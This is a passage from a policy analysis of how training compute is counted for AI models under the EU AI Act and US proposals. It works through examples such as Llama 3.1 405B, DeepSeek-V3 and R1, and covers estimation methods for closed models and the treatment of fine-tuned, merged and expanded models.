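| The US proposal of 2024, if it required companies to add up all the stages | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| The Commission's cumulative count | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Everything, including evaluations | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

All five totals could be accurate. If a company announces its model's training compute without explaining what it included, outsiders therefore learn little about whether the model is above or below a nearby threshold. International comparisons have the same problem. If the US proposal had become law, a company would have had to report different totals to the US and the EU from the same records.

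### Whether post-training belongs in the count

Heim and Koessler objected to counting post-training compute because scaling laws describe only pre-training, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and recounting every fine-tuned version would be a great burden.

They cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. This supports their case against counting post-training compute, at least for the methods of that time. If 1% more compute can have the effect of a 5-fold increase, a regulator would learn almost nothing about the improvement from adding that 1% to the total. They recommended that legislators allow for such gains when choosing the threshold, and that testers apply post-training to a model before evaluating it, to see its full abilities.

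When lawmakers wrote the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. The growth of reinforcement learning was already reducing that share by April 2025, when the AI Office wrote in its draft that pre-training was still the "vast majority" of the total for the most advanced models. On that basis, it planned to have providers estimate only pre-training compute in advance. In the final guidelines, the Commission instead asks for an advance estimate of the cumulative total.

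As post-training grows, the dispute matters for a wider range of models. If post-training adds 1% to pre-training compute, the choice of counting method changes which side of the threshold a model falls on only if its pre-training used between 9.9 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. If post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, the choice matters for every model with between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations of pre-training. A company could also stay below a threshold that counted only pre-training by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, without making its model any weaker.

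Heim and Koessler's argument about evidence still has some force. An operation in reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily improve a model as much as an operation in pre-training, and nobody has a reliable rate for converting one into the other. The Commission adds them together as if they were equal. But counting only pre-training now has the same weakness, because it gives reinforcement learning no weight, and developers would not spend so much on it if it were worth nothing. Heim and Koessler expected compute to become a worse proxy if pre-training became less important to a model's final abilities, although they thought this would happen gradually.

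Recounting is less of a burden under the Commission's rules than feared. Fine-tuning that adds 1% to a model's training compute is well within the error margin, and the Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. It has separate rules for other companies that modify the model.

Compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. A developer can plan a pre-training run precisely because it knows the size of the model and the amount of data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training data, and the developer may not know in advance how much it will write or how much of that will be useful. If writing takes two operations per parameter per token, training takes six, and the developer trains on a quarter of what the model writes, each token used for training takes 14 operations per parameter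 instead of six. A developer that used the 6PD formula alone would report less than half of the compute.

The hardware method can overcount reinforcement learning, because chips run at a much lower share of their peak speed during it than during pre-training. If a company runs 20,000 H100s for 30 days, it performs about 1.5 × 10^25 operations at the 30% that is typical of pre-training, but only about 5 × 10^24 at 10%. A provider that used the 30% figure for both stages would count enough operations from reinforcement learning alone to put the model above the 10^25 threshold, when the real amount was about half the threshold.

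Counting post-training is still the better choice. The Commission's rule is harder to apply than Heim and Koessler's, but a count that left out a stage as large as pre-training would no longer measure what matters under the law. Epoch AI points out that regulators often leave out distillation, synthetic data, reward models and post-training for reasoning. The Commission counts post-training for reasoning and private synthetic data, but not the training of reward models or of the parent models used in distillation, so a company can still shift some of its compute into uncounted work.

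Counting more kinds of compute also puts more models over the threshold, which has not changed. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will have to base the new number on the cumulative count, because a number based only on pre-training would be too low for models trained with a large amount of reinforcement learning.

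## Counting actual models, open and closed

Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have published enough about some of their models for outsiders to calculate the training compute with both of the Commission's formulas and compare the results. Most leading developers publish neither the size of their models nor the amount of training data, so outsiders have to estimate training compute from cluster size, cost or test scores.

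### Llama 3.1 405B

In Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company reports that it trained its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model is dense, so the 6PD shortcut applies:

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta gives the same total. It is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the old US one.

Meta knew this number before it started training, because it had a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. To find the model size that would make the best use of that budget, it trained a series of small models with budgets of 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations. Extrapolating from these, Meta estimated that it should train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens, which is close to what it then built. The Commission's demand for an estimate before pre-training therefore looks reasonable, at least for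 this stage. The small models would not count towards the EU total, since Meta used them only to choose the size.

The shortcut is slightly too low because it omits the comparisons between tokens. In a guide to measuring how fast its chips train this model, Nvidia puts one training passage of 8,192 tokens at 2.17 × 10^16 operations, while the shortcut gives 1.99 × 10^16. If the 9% difference applied to all the training data, the total would be 4.1 × 10^25 operations. Meta later trained on passages of up to 128,000 tokens, for which the comparisons add much more.

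The other formula starts from chip-hours. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, a repackaged version of the model, repeats Meta's figure of 30.84 million H100 chip-hours. That is 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds, and at the FP16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s the chips could have done 1.1 × 10^26 operations. If they did 3.8 × 10^25, they averaged about 35% of their peak.

Meta reports higher utilisation, 38 to 43% depending on the setup. The table shows how the hardware estimate changes under different assumptions.

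| Assumption | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 35% of FP16 peak, which matches the count from the design | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 41%, Meta's figure for 16,384 chips | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 50%, the Commission's assumption for its Model B | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| 35% of FP8 peak, if an outsider guesses the wrong precision | 7.7 × 10^25 |

The gap between 35% and 41% probably comes from time when the chips were not training. A cluster of 16,384 chips, each running at Meta's reported speed of 400 TFLOP/s, would finish 3.8 × 10^25 operations in about 67 days, but 30.84 million chip-hours is 78 days on such a cluster. Meta's list of interruptions includes 148 from faulty chips and 72 from faulty chip memory. The chip-hours may also include some post-training. Engineers usually quote the speed of a run that is going well, so a provider that uses the hardware formula needs the average speed over all the hours it counts,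 including idle hours.

All four results are above 10^25, so the choice doesn't affect Llama 3.1 405B's EU classification. For a model with a quarter of its chip-hours, 35% would give 9.6 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, and 41% would give 1.1 × 10^25, above it.

Meta's total covers only pre-training, while the EU's cumulative count adds fine-tuning and private synthetic data. Meta says it fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 models on more than 25 million synthetic examples. If these averaged 1,000 tokens and the 405B model wrote them all, generating them took about 2 × 10^22 operations. Even if Meta generated 100 examples for each one it kept, they would add about 5% to its total.

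### DeepSeek-V3 and the mixture-of-experts problem

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of it consists of separate blocks called experts. For each token, the model scores the experts and uses only the few with the highest scores, plus a small number of shared experts that process every token.

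DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. With its 37 billion active parameters, the shortcut gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. With all 671 billion parameters, it gives about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

The count should include only active parameters, because an expert that the model skips does no arithmetic for that token. DeepSeek reports using 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours for pre-training, in which the chips could have done at most 1.9 × 10^25 operations at their peak FP8 rate. A total of 6 × 10^25, which comes from treating the mixture-of-experts model as if it were dense, is therefore physically impossible.

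*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, follows the same practice in comparing open models. It puts Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, at 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all the parameters would have given 4 × 10^25, again wrongly putting the model above the EU threshold of 10^25. The error grows with the share of parameters not used for each token, and is about 18-fold for DeepSeek-V3 and 31-fold for Trinity Large.

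| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Count from the design (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.664 million (H800) |
| Most the chips could do in FP16 (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
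| Implied share of FP16 peak | 35% | 35% |
| Rental cost at $2 per chip-hour | $62 million | $5.3 million |

The matching 35% figures are partly a coincidence. DeepSeek did much of the training in FP8, and its utilisation was only about 17% of the FP8 peak. An outsider who knew about the FP8 training and assumed a typical utilisation of 30 to 50% would have estimated between 5.7 × 10^24 and 9.5 × 10^24 operations, up to almost three times the 3.3 × 10^24 counted from the design. That count leaves out the extra work of training the model to predict several tokens ahead, so the true total may be a little higher.

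Both runs cost about $16 million per 10^25 operations at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This is more than twice the $7 million calculated by Clark and by Heim and Koessler, because they assumed more operations per chip-hour than either developer achieved. It is also closer to the Commission's "tens of millions".

DeepSeek released V3 five months after Llama 3.1 405B and used less than a tenth of the compute. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, V3 scored 88.5% and Llama 87.3%, each by its own developer's measurement, and DeepSeek claims that V3 beats all other open models in most areas. The EU's presumption nonetheless covers Llama but not V3. Counting every parameter would bring V3 under the presumption, but the total would include operations that never took place. The Commission can still designate a model like V3 if it thinks the model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

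### What reinforcement learning added to R1

DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, from the V3 base model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company lists what this took in H800 chip-hours:

- **101,000 hours** to train R1-Zero, an earlier version, on 512 chips for about 198 hours.
- **5,000 hours** to create data for fine-tuning.
- **41,000 hours** to train R1 itself, on the same 512 chips for about 80 hours.

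The 147,000 hours are about 5% of the 2.788 million that DeepSeek reports for V3, including its later training stages. The share of operations was probably smaller. If the chips ran at 5 to 20% of peak, as Epoch AI assumed for reinforcement learning, 147,000 hours in FP16 would be 2.6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^23 operations, or roughly 1 to 3% of V3's pre-training.

A rough count based on how the model was trained supports this. When DeepSeek trained a smaller model in the same way, each step used 512 answers of up to 32,768 tokens, and R1-Zero's training ran for more than 8,000 steps. If R1-Zero had the same settings and every answer reached the maximum length, 8,000 steps would have produced about 1.3 × 10^11 tokens. Writing a token takes two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six, which gives 4 × 10^22 operations. That would be about 11% of the operations R1-Zero's GPU-hours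 could supply at peak FP16 speed, which is within Epoch AI's range. The actual answers were surely shorter on average.

R1 was therefore well below the EU threshold by any count. Even if the chips had run at full FP8 speed throughout, 147,000 hours would have added only about 10^24 operations, for a total of roughly 4.5 × 10^24.

It is less clear whether all 147,000 hours would belong in the EU count. R1-Zero, a separate model, took more than two thirds of them. If DeepSeek used R1-Zero only as an experiment or to generate training data, the guidelines seem to exclude the compute used to train it. DeepSeek also ran preparatory experiments for R1 on a 30-billion-parameter model, and it states that its cost figures for V3 exclude earlier research. Outsiders who repeat a developer's cost figures often don't mention these exclusions.

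Post-training's small share of R1's compute is weak evidence about later models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, a developer starting from 4 × 10^22 operations would exceed the compute used for V3's entire pre-training in eight months.

### How outsiders estimate closed models

For closed models, outsiders estimate training compute from whatever details the company has revealed. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 has 33 entries. Nine have "high-precision" estimates, and eight have no numerical estimate, only a judgement that they are probably above 10^25. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25 but could be above it.

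The best evidence is usually a description of the training run. Epoch AI estimated the compute for GPT-4 from the chips and the training time, and did the same for xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3 with help from Elon Musk's public statements. For some models, such as ByteDance's Doubao-pro, it used a parameter count and a dataset size. These estimates use the same inputs as the counts above, but outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation, the precision or the number of active parameters.

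Cost is a weaker guide to training compute, partly because the result depends heavily on the assumed rental price. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 operations from a reported training cost and a French cloud company's rental prices. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. A training bill of $30 million would buy 20 million hours at the low price and 10 million at the high one. At 35% of FP16 peak, that is 2.5 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The bill may also include staff, experiments or failed runs.

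#### Estimating from test scores

When a company reveals nothing about a model's training, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come from this method.

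Epoch AI tested the method by estimating the compute of models with known totals as if they were closed. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5. In two of the seven comparisons, the method put a model above the EU threshold when its true compute was below it. It estimated Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 (true figure 7.9 × 10^24) and one of the Llama 3 models at 2 × 10^25 (true figure 6.3 × 10^24). Both true figures were within a factor of two of the threshold, where a regulator would most want an accurate estimate.

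The method's largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, an earlier mixture-of-experts model, whose compute it estimated at 4.6 times the true figure. The method assumes that a model turns compute into test scores about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve, so it overestimates compute for models with better training methods. Epoch AI tried to limit this by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It didn't use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later and better algorithms would have inflated the estimate. It also didn't use the method for reasoning models like OpenAI's o1, which get some of their performance from extra computing while they answer.

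Some entries rest on still looser comparisons. Inflection said that its 2.5 model took 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI raised this to 10^25, assuming that Inflection had used at least as much compute as for its previous, weaker model. OpenAI's video generator Sora is on the list because people preferred its videos to those of Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 operations, and because OpenAI had enough hardware. In its spending analysis, Epoch AI estimated that a faster version, Sora Turbo, took between 10^24 and 10^26 operations.

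These estimates are good enough for a rough count of large models, since errors in both directions partly cancel out. They are much less useful for deciding whether a particular company has broken the law.

#### Anthropic's statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Companies occasionally narrow the range themselves. On 2 March 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a correction by Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI. Mollick wrote that Anthropic had contacted him to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic also told him that future models would be much bigger.

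The two parts of the statement are consistent. Meta's and DeepSeek's runs would have cost $16 million per 10^25 operations. At that rate, $30 million buys about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, while a model of 10^26 would cost about $160 million. Epoch AI used Anthropic's comments to estimate that training the model took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1 × 10^26 operations, with a central value of 3.4 × 10^25.

That whole range is above the EU threshold, which Anthropic didn't address. Anthropic gave no count or method, and its claim reached the public second-hand. The wording "would not be considered" also makes it unclear which activities the company had included. The US reporting duty had lapsed six weeks earlier, so the US government was not entitled to a figure under the revoked order.

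### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

Earlier GPT models each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed this pattern, its pre-training would have needed about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, by post-training a smaller model. OpenAI has not published a figure for either model, so Epoch AI inferred this from what the new training methods could do and the pressures OpenAI was under.

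Epoch AI estimates that the new reinforcement-learning methods let a developer cut pre-training by roughly a factor of ten without losing performance. For illustration, it supposes that OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new methods, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could perform as well. Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

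This explains how OpenAI could have built a better model with less compute, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better one. According to Epoch AI, it didn't have time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model takes more experiments, and each one takes more compute because the model has to write so many answers. It also needs high-quality training tasks, which people have to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

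The account is plausible, but its dollar figures are imprecise. At $16 million per 10^25 operations, $200 million would pay for about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in GPT-4.5's pre-training, nearly twice the figure in Epoch AI's own table. In a note to the same article, Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which it estimates cost around $500 million.

Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 also doesn't settle whether GPT-5 was above 10^26, because Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 fall on both sides of that line. Epoch AI says there is no obvious answer to whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its synthetic data. The EU guidelines leave out the larger model's training but count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is kept private, so a provider's official figure could differ from Epoch AI's even if both had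 perfect information.

If Epoch AI is right, the case also shows that inferring a model's compute from its quality can mislead. Epoch AI itself made a similar inference when it listed GPT-4.1 as above 10^25, partly because the model outperformed GPT-4.5. That conclusion is safer because 10^25 is far below any estimate for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the next generation of models would need more compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large part of total compute, and developers could then scale it further only by raising the whole budget. Outsiders will struggle to check this prediction. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

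### How a regulator could check a provider's figure

A regulator can estimate training compute better than outsiders can because it can ask for the inputs to both formulas. For the design count, it needs the number of active parameters and the number of tokens. Anyone can read the parameter count off an open model, and a regulator could inspect a closed model's configuration files. The finished model doesn't record the number of tokens, so the regulator would have to get it from the training logs, which show the number of steps and the number of tokens in each. Meta used about 16 million tokens per step for Llama 3.1 405B, so a log of the whole run should contain a little under a million steps.

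The time per step gives another check. In Nvidia's guide, a test run processes 252 passages of 8,192 tokens in 12.8 seconds, or about 161,000 tokens per second. A provider that claimed a training speed far above or below what its chips can manage would need to explain the difference.

For the hardware count, the regulator could ask for the cloud company's bills, which come from someone other than the provider. Chip-hours multiplied by peak speed give a ceiling, and if that is below the EU threshold of 10^25, the regulator doesn't need to know the utilisation. The regulator has to choose the peak speed carefully, though. For DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, the ceiling is 9.5 × 10^24 in FP16 but 1.9 × 10^25 in FP8. Since DeepSeek trained partly in FP8, the regulator would have to use the higher ceiling and then check the design count.

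Dividing the design count by the ceiling gives the implied utilisation, which should be normal for that kind of training. Suppose a provider reports 8 × 10^24 operations but was billed for 20 million H100-hours. The implied utilisation is 11% in FP16, which is plausible for reinforcement learning but suspiciously low for pre-training. Either the chips sat idle much of the time or the provider left something out. The regulator would need the chip-hours for each stage to tell which.

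Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole companies. It estimated that OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s based on the electric power OpenAI had disclosed, and 1.64 million based on its reported cloud spending. The two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000 for the end of 2024. The evidence on Anthropic conflicts. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, while press reports put its 2025 cloud spending at 42% of OpenAI's. OpenAI may have been wrong about its rival, or Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them, and a regulator could find out by asking Anthropic.

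A regulator can rule out most of a small developer's models from the size of its cluster alone, but can't do this for a large developer. A company that has never had more than 2,000 H100s would need about 170 days at 35% of FP16 peak to reach 10^25 operations. A tenth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, running for 90 days at 30% of FP16 peak, could do about 4 × 10^26 operations, or 40 times the EU threshold. For a company of that size, the regulator has to know which jobs the chips were running. Large developers keep such records because they need software to share out the chips. Meta, for example, assigns its training jobs through a single scheduler for all its data centres.

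Those records would also be the best way to find work that a provider left out of its count, such as synthetic data that another team generated months earlier. Neither formula can reveal such omissions, because both use the provider's own account of what the training run included.

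## Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

Developers usually keep changing a model after they first train it, by fine-tuning it, distilling it into a smaller model or merging it with others, and other companies do the same with their own copies. To count the training compute of the result, a regulator has to decide whether it is a new model and who is responsible for it. The AI Act's recitals accept that modifying a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but the Act sets no test for when that has happened.

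### One model from pre-training onwards

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines define "model" broadly for the original provider. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and any later work on it by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, is part of the same model, before and after release. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 would therefore be a single model, although they behave quite differently.

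Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and releases it. It later adds 1.5 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning and then another 1 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. Recital 111 mentions only work done "prior to deployment", so the company might argue that the count stopped at the first release. The Commission evidently disagrees, because it tells providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

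The broad definition lets a provider update one set of technical documents instead of starting again with each version. But it also means that a provider of a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use.

The definition also broadens the reach of the August 2027 deadline, which the Commission applies throughout the lifecycle of models that were on the EU market before August 2025. A much more capable version released in 2026 would therefore seem to get that deadline too, as long as the provider built it on the old pre-training run.

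### When another company changes the model

Different rules apply to a downstream modifier, a company that changes a model without acting for the original provider. The European Commission holds that a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission compares this rule with ordinary product law, under which a product overhauled to change its performance or purpose may count as new.

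A company that modified Llama 3.1 405B would become a provider if the modification used more than about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, equivalent to training the whole model on roughly 5.2 trillion more tokens. This would cost about $20 million, based on the rental cost of Meta's run. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the test and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

It can be unclear who modified a model. Many companies fine-tune a closed model through the original provider's website, supplying examples while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would favor treating the original provider as the one who modified the model.

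#### If the modifier doesn't know the original figure

A modifier that can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute uses a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. The table shows how far the fallback could be from a third of the original model's actual training compute.

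| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | A third of it | Fallback if the figure were unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

Anyone can estimate the training compute of Llama and DeepSeek-V3, so the fallback threshold wouldn't apply to them. For a model like Grok 4, a modifier that couldn't estimate the original training compute would face a threshold about 50 times lower than a modifier that knew it would. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, the fallback threshold corresponds to only about $50,000 of computing.

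According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, providers record their computational resources in the documentation they keep for the AI Office. The separate documentation for companies that build on the model covers its tasks, technical integration and training data. A modifier that wants to use the higher threshold may therefore have to ask the original provider for the compute figure. The provider has little reason to share it and may prefer to keep it secret.

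#### Why the test is relative

The Commission set the threshold as a share of the original model's training compute because training on the same data takes more operations for a larger model. Fine-tuning on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 operations for a model with 10 billion parameters and 2.4 × 10^24 for one with 400 billion. With a fixed threshold, a company could fall under the rules simply because it had chosen the larger model.

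The relative test adjusts for a model's size but not for how much data it was originally trained on. In the guidelines' annex, Model F has 2.5 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, while Model C has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion. Training either model on another 5 trillion tokens would take 42% of the original compute for Model F and 14% for Model C, so only the company modifying Model F would become a provider. This may be reasonable, since 5 trillion tokens probably change a model less if it has already been trained on 36 trillion, but the Commission doesn't make that argument.

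#### The duties that follow

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its modification. Its copyright policy and training data summary cover only the data it used. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there.

If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the modified one is too. Whoever modified it has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The Commission argues that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. By implication, the original provider should allow for the effects of smaller modifications in its own assessment.

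A modification that uses little compute can still change a model a great deal. Turning V3 into R1 took DeepSeek roughly 1 to 3% as many operations as pre-training V3. Another company doing the same work would have stayed 10 to 40 times below the one-third threshold, even though R1 reasons far better than V3. The Commission could still call such a change significant, since the threshold is only indicative. But in its FAQ, the Commission presents one third as the point at which modifiers become providers, and companies will probably rely on that.

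### A total above 10^25 with nobody to report it

The one-third test and the 10^25 threshold can conflict. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another modifies it with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but the modification used 31% of the original training compute, just under one third. The Commission gives no example of this kind, so this reading is an inference from its wording.

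The modifier is therefore not a provider under the test. The original provider's count remains at 8 × 10^24, because another company's work is not part of the original model's lifecycle. Neither company has to notify the Commission, although either would have had to if it had done all the work itself.

If the modifier had used 2.8 × 10^24 operations, or 35% of the original model's training compute, it would have become a provider. Its count would then presumably include the original model's compute, for a total of 1.08 × 10^25, and the Commission would presume systemic risk. About half a million dollars of extra computing would have moved the company from having no provider duties to the strictest class.

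This gap exists for any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, since adding a third to a smaller total doesn't reach the threshold. It could widen if several companies modified a model in turn, each using less than a third of the compute that had trained the model it received. If the Commission designated such a model, it would still have to decide which company was responsible for it.

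### Adding later training to the total in US bills

California's legislators faced the same problem with a threshold of 10^26 operations. They passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), the bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would also have covered models made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, at a cost of more than $10 million.

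For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 is close to the EU's threshold of one third of the original compute. For a model of 5 × 10^26, the bill's threshold would be 6% of the original compute, while the EU test would allow up to 1.7 × 10^26. A fixed threshold becomes stricter relative to the original compute as models grow. It is also easier to apply, because the modifier only needs to know that the original model is covered. The bill would have classed models with less fine-tuning as "covered model derivatives", along with unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

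Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill as counting fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations, so a developer could have pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with 4 × 10^25 and stayed outside the bill with a total of 1.3 × 10^26. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, closes that gap by adding later training to the original total. The sum alone doesn't settle which company the total counts toward when two companies did the training.

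An earlier draft of SB 1047, from May 2024, covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, as measured by common benchmarks. That would have included models that became capable by other means. It would also have required developers and the state to agree on the benchmarks.

#### A 15% rule

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a different rule for Executive Order 14110, whose threshold did not mention fine-tuning. They recommended counting fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold only when it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, in one round or several combined. They did not want regulators to add up all fine-tuning, since Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone.

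They derived the 15% from a scaling law in which a model's loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Loss measurements vary by about 1%, so they wanted a 2% fall to be confident of a real improvement. That takes 14.4% more compute, since 1.144^−0.15 ≈ 0.98, and they rounded this up to 15%. By the same formula, the EU's threshold of one-third more compute corresponds to a fall in loss of about 4%.

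The calculation shows how much extra compute produces a detectable improvement, which is not necessarily a dangerous one. The scaling law also describes pre-training on broad data, while fine-tuning often targets one skill. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite Minerva, which improved markedly at mathematics after fine-tuning with less than 10% of its original compute, and a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1%. Both would fall below the 15% line and far below a third.

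They also claim that their rule would make models of 1.5 × 10^25 operations subject to the US threshold, which doesn't follow. Adding 15% to such a model gives 1.7 × 10^25, about a sixth of the threshold. They seem to have mistakenly taken 15% of 10^26 instead. The rule still works, and it would close the gap in the EU example above, because a modification of 31% would count.

### Merged models

In the simplest kind of merging, a developer averages each pair of corresponding parameters in two models of the same design. For two models with 400 billion parameters each, this takes about 8 × 10^11 operations, which one H100 could do in less than a thousandth of a second at its peak FP16 speed.

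The European Commission nevertheless requires the cumulative count to include the compute that went into the combined weights. If a company trains two models independently, with 6 × 10^24 operations each, and merges them, the total is 1.2 × 10^25. The company then has to notify the Commission, though neither model alone would have required it. This example and the next are again inferences from the guidelines.

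Two independently trained models usually store what they have learned in different places, so simple averaging tends to produce a worse model than either of them. The company would therefore have a good case for contesting the presumption.

Merging works better when two models have a common ancestor. Suppose a company pre-trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 operations, makes two fine-tuned versions with 5 × 10^23 each, and merges them. The total is 7 × 10^24 if the base counts once, but 1.3 × 10^25, above the EU threshold of 10^25, if it counts once for each version. The Commission doesn't address which count is correct.

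Counting the base model's training once is more sensible, because that training happened only once. Developers also average many snapshots from a single training run to get a more stable model. If a developer averaged ten snapshots, counting the earlier training again for each one would multiply the total almost tenfold without any additional training.

#### Who is the provider of a merged model?

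An outside company could download two open models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, and merge them by averaging their weights. Under a literal reading of the one-third test, the modification is only the averaging, which takes almost no compute. The company would then not be a provider, and nobody would have to report the merged model, even though its total is 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

The AI Office could instead treat the second model's training as part of the modification of the first. The modification's compute would then equal 100% of the original compute, which would make the company a provider. This fits the rule that the compute used to train merged weights counts, but the Commission wrote that rule for the cumulative total and did not repeat it for modifiers. The literal reading therefore seems more likely to hold.

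The broader reading would also include people who merge models on a home computer, though the AI Act applies only to those who supply a model in the course of a commercial activity. A practical compromise would be to make a company responsible when its merged model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations and the model outperforms the ones it was made from.

#### Growing a larger model from a smaller one

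Developers can also copy a trained model's parameters into part of a larger new model and train the result. Pistillo and Villalobos call this model expansion, and they found reports of it using 20 to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. The Commission's cumulative count includes the small model's training. But an expanded model that took 8 × 10^24 operations in total might match one trained from scratch with 1.6 × 10^25 while staying below the EU's 10^25 threshold.

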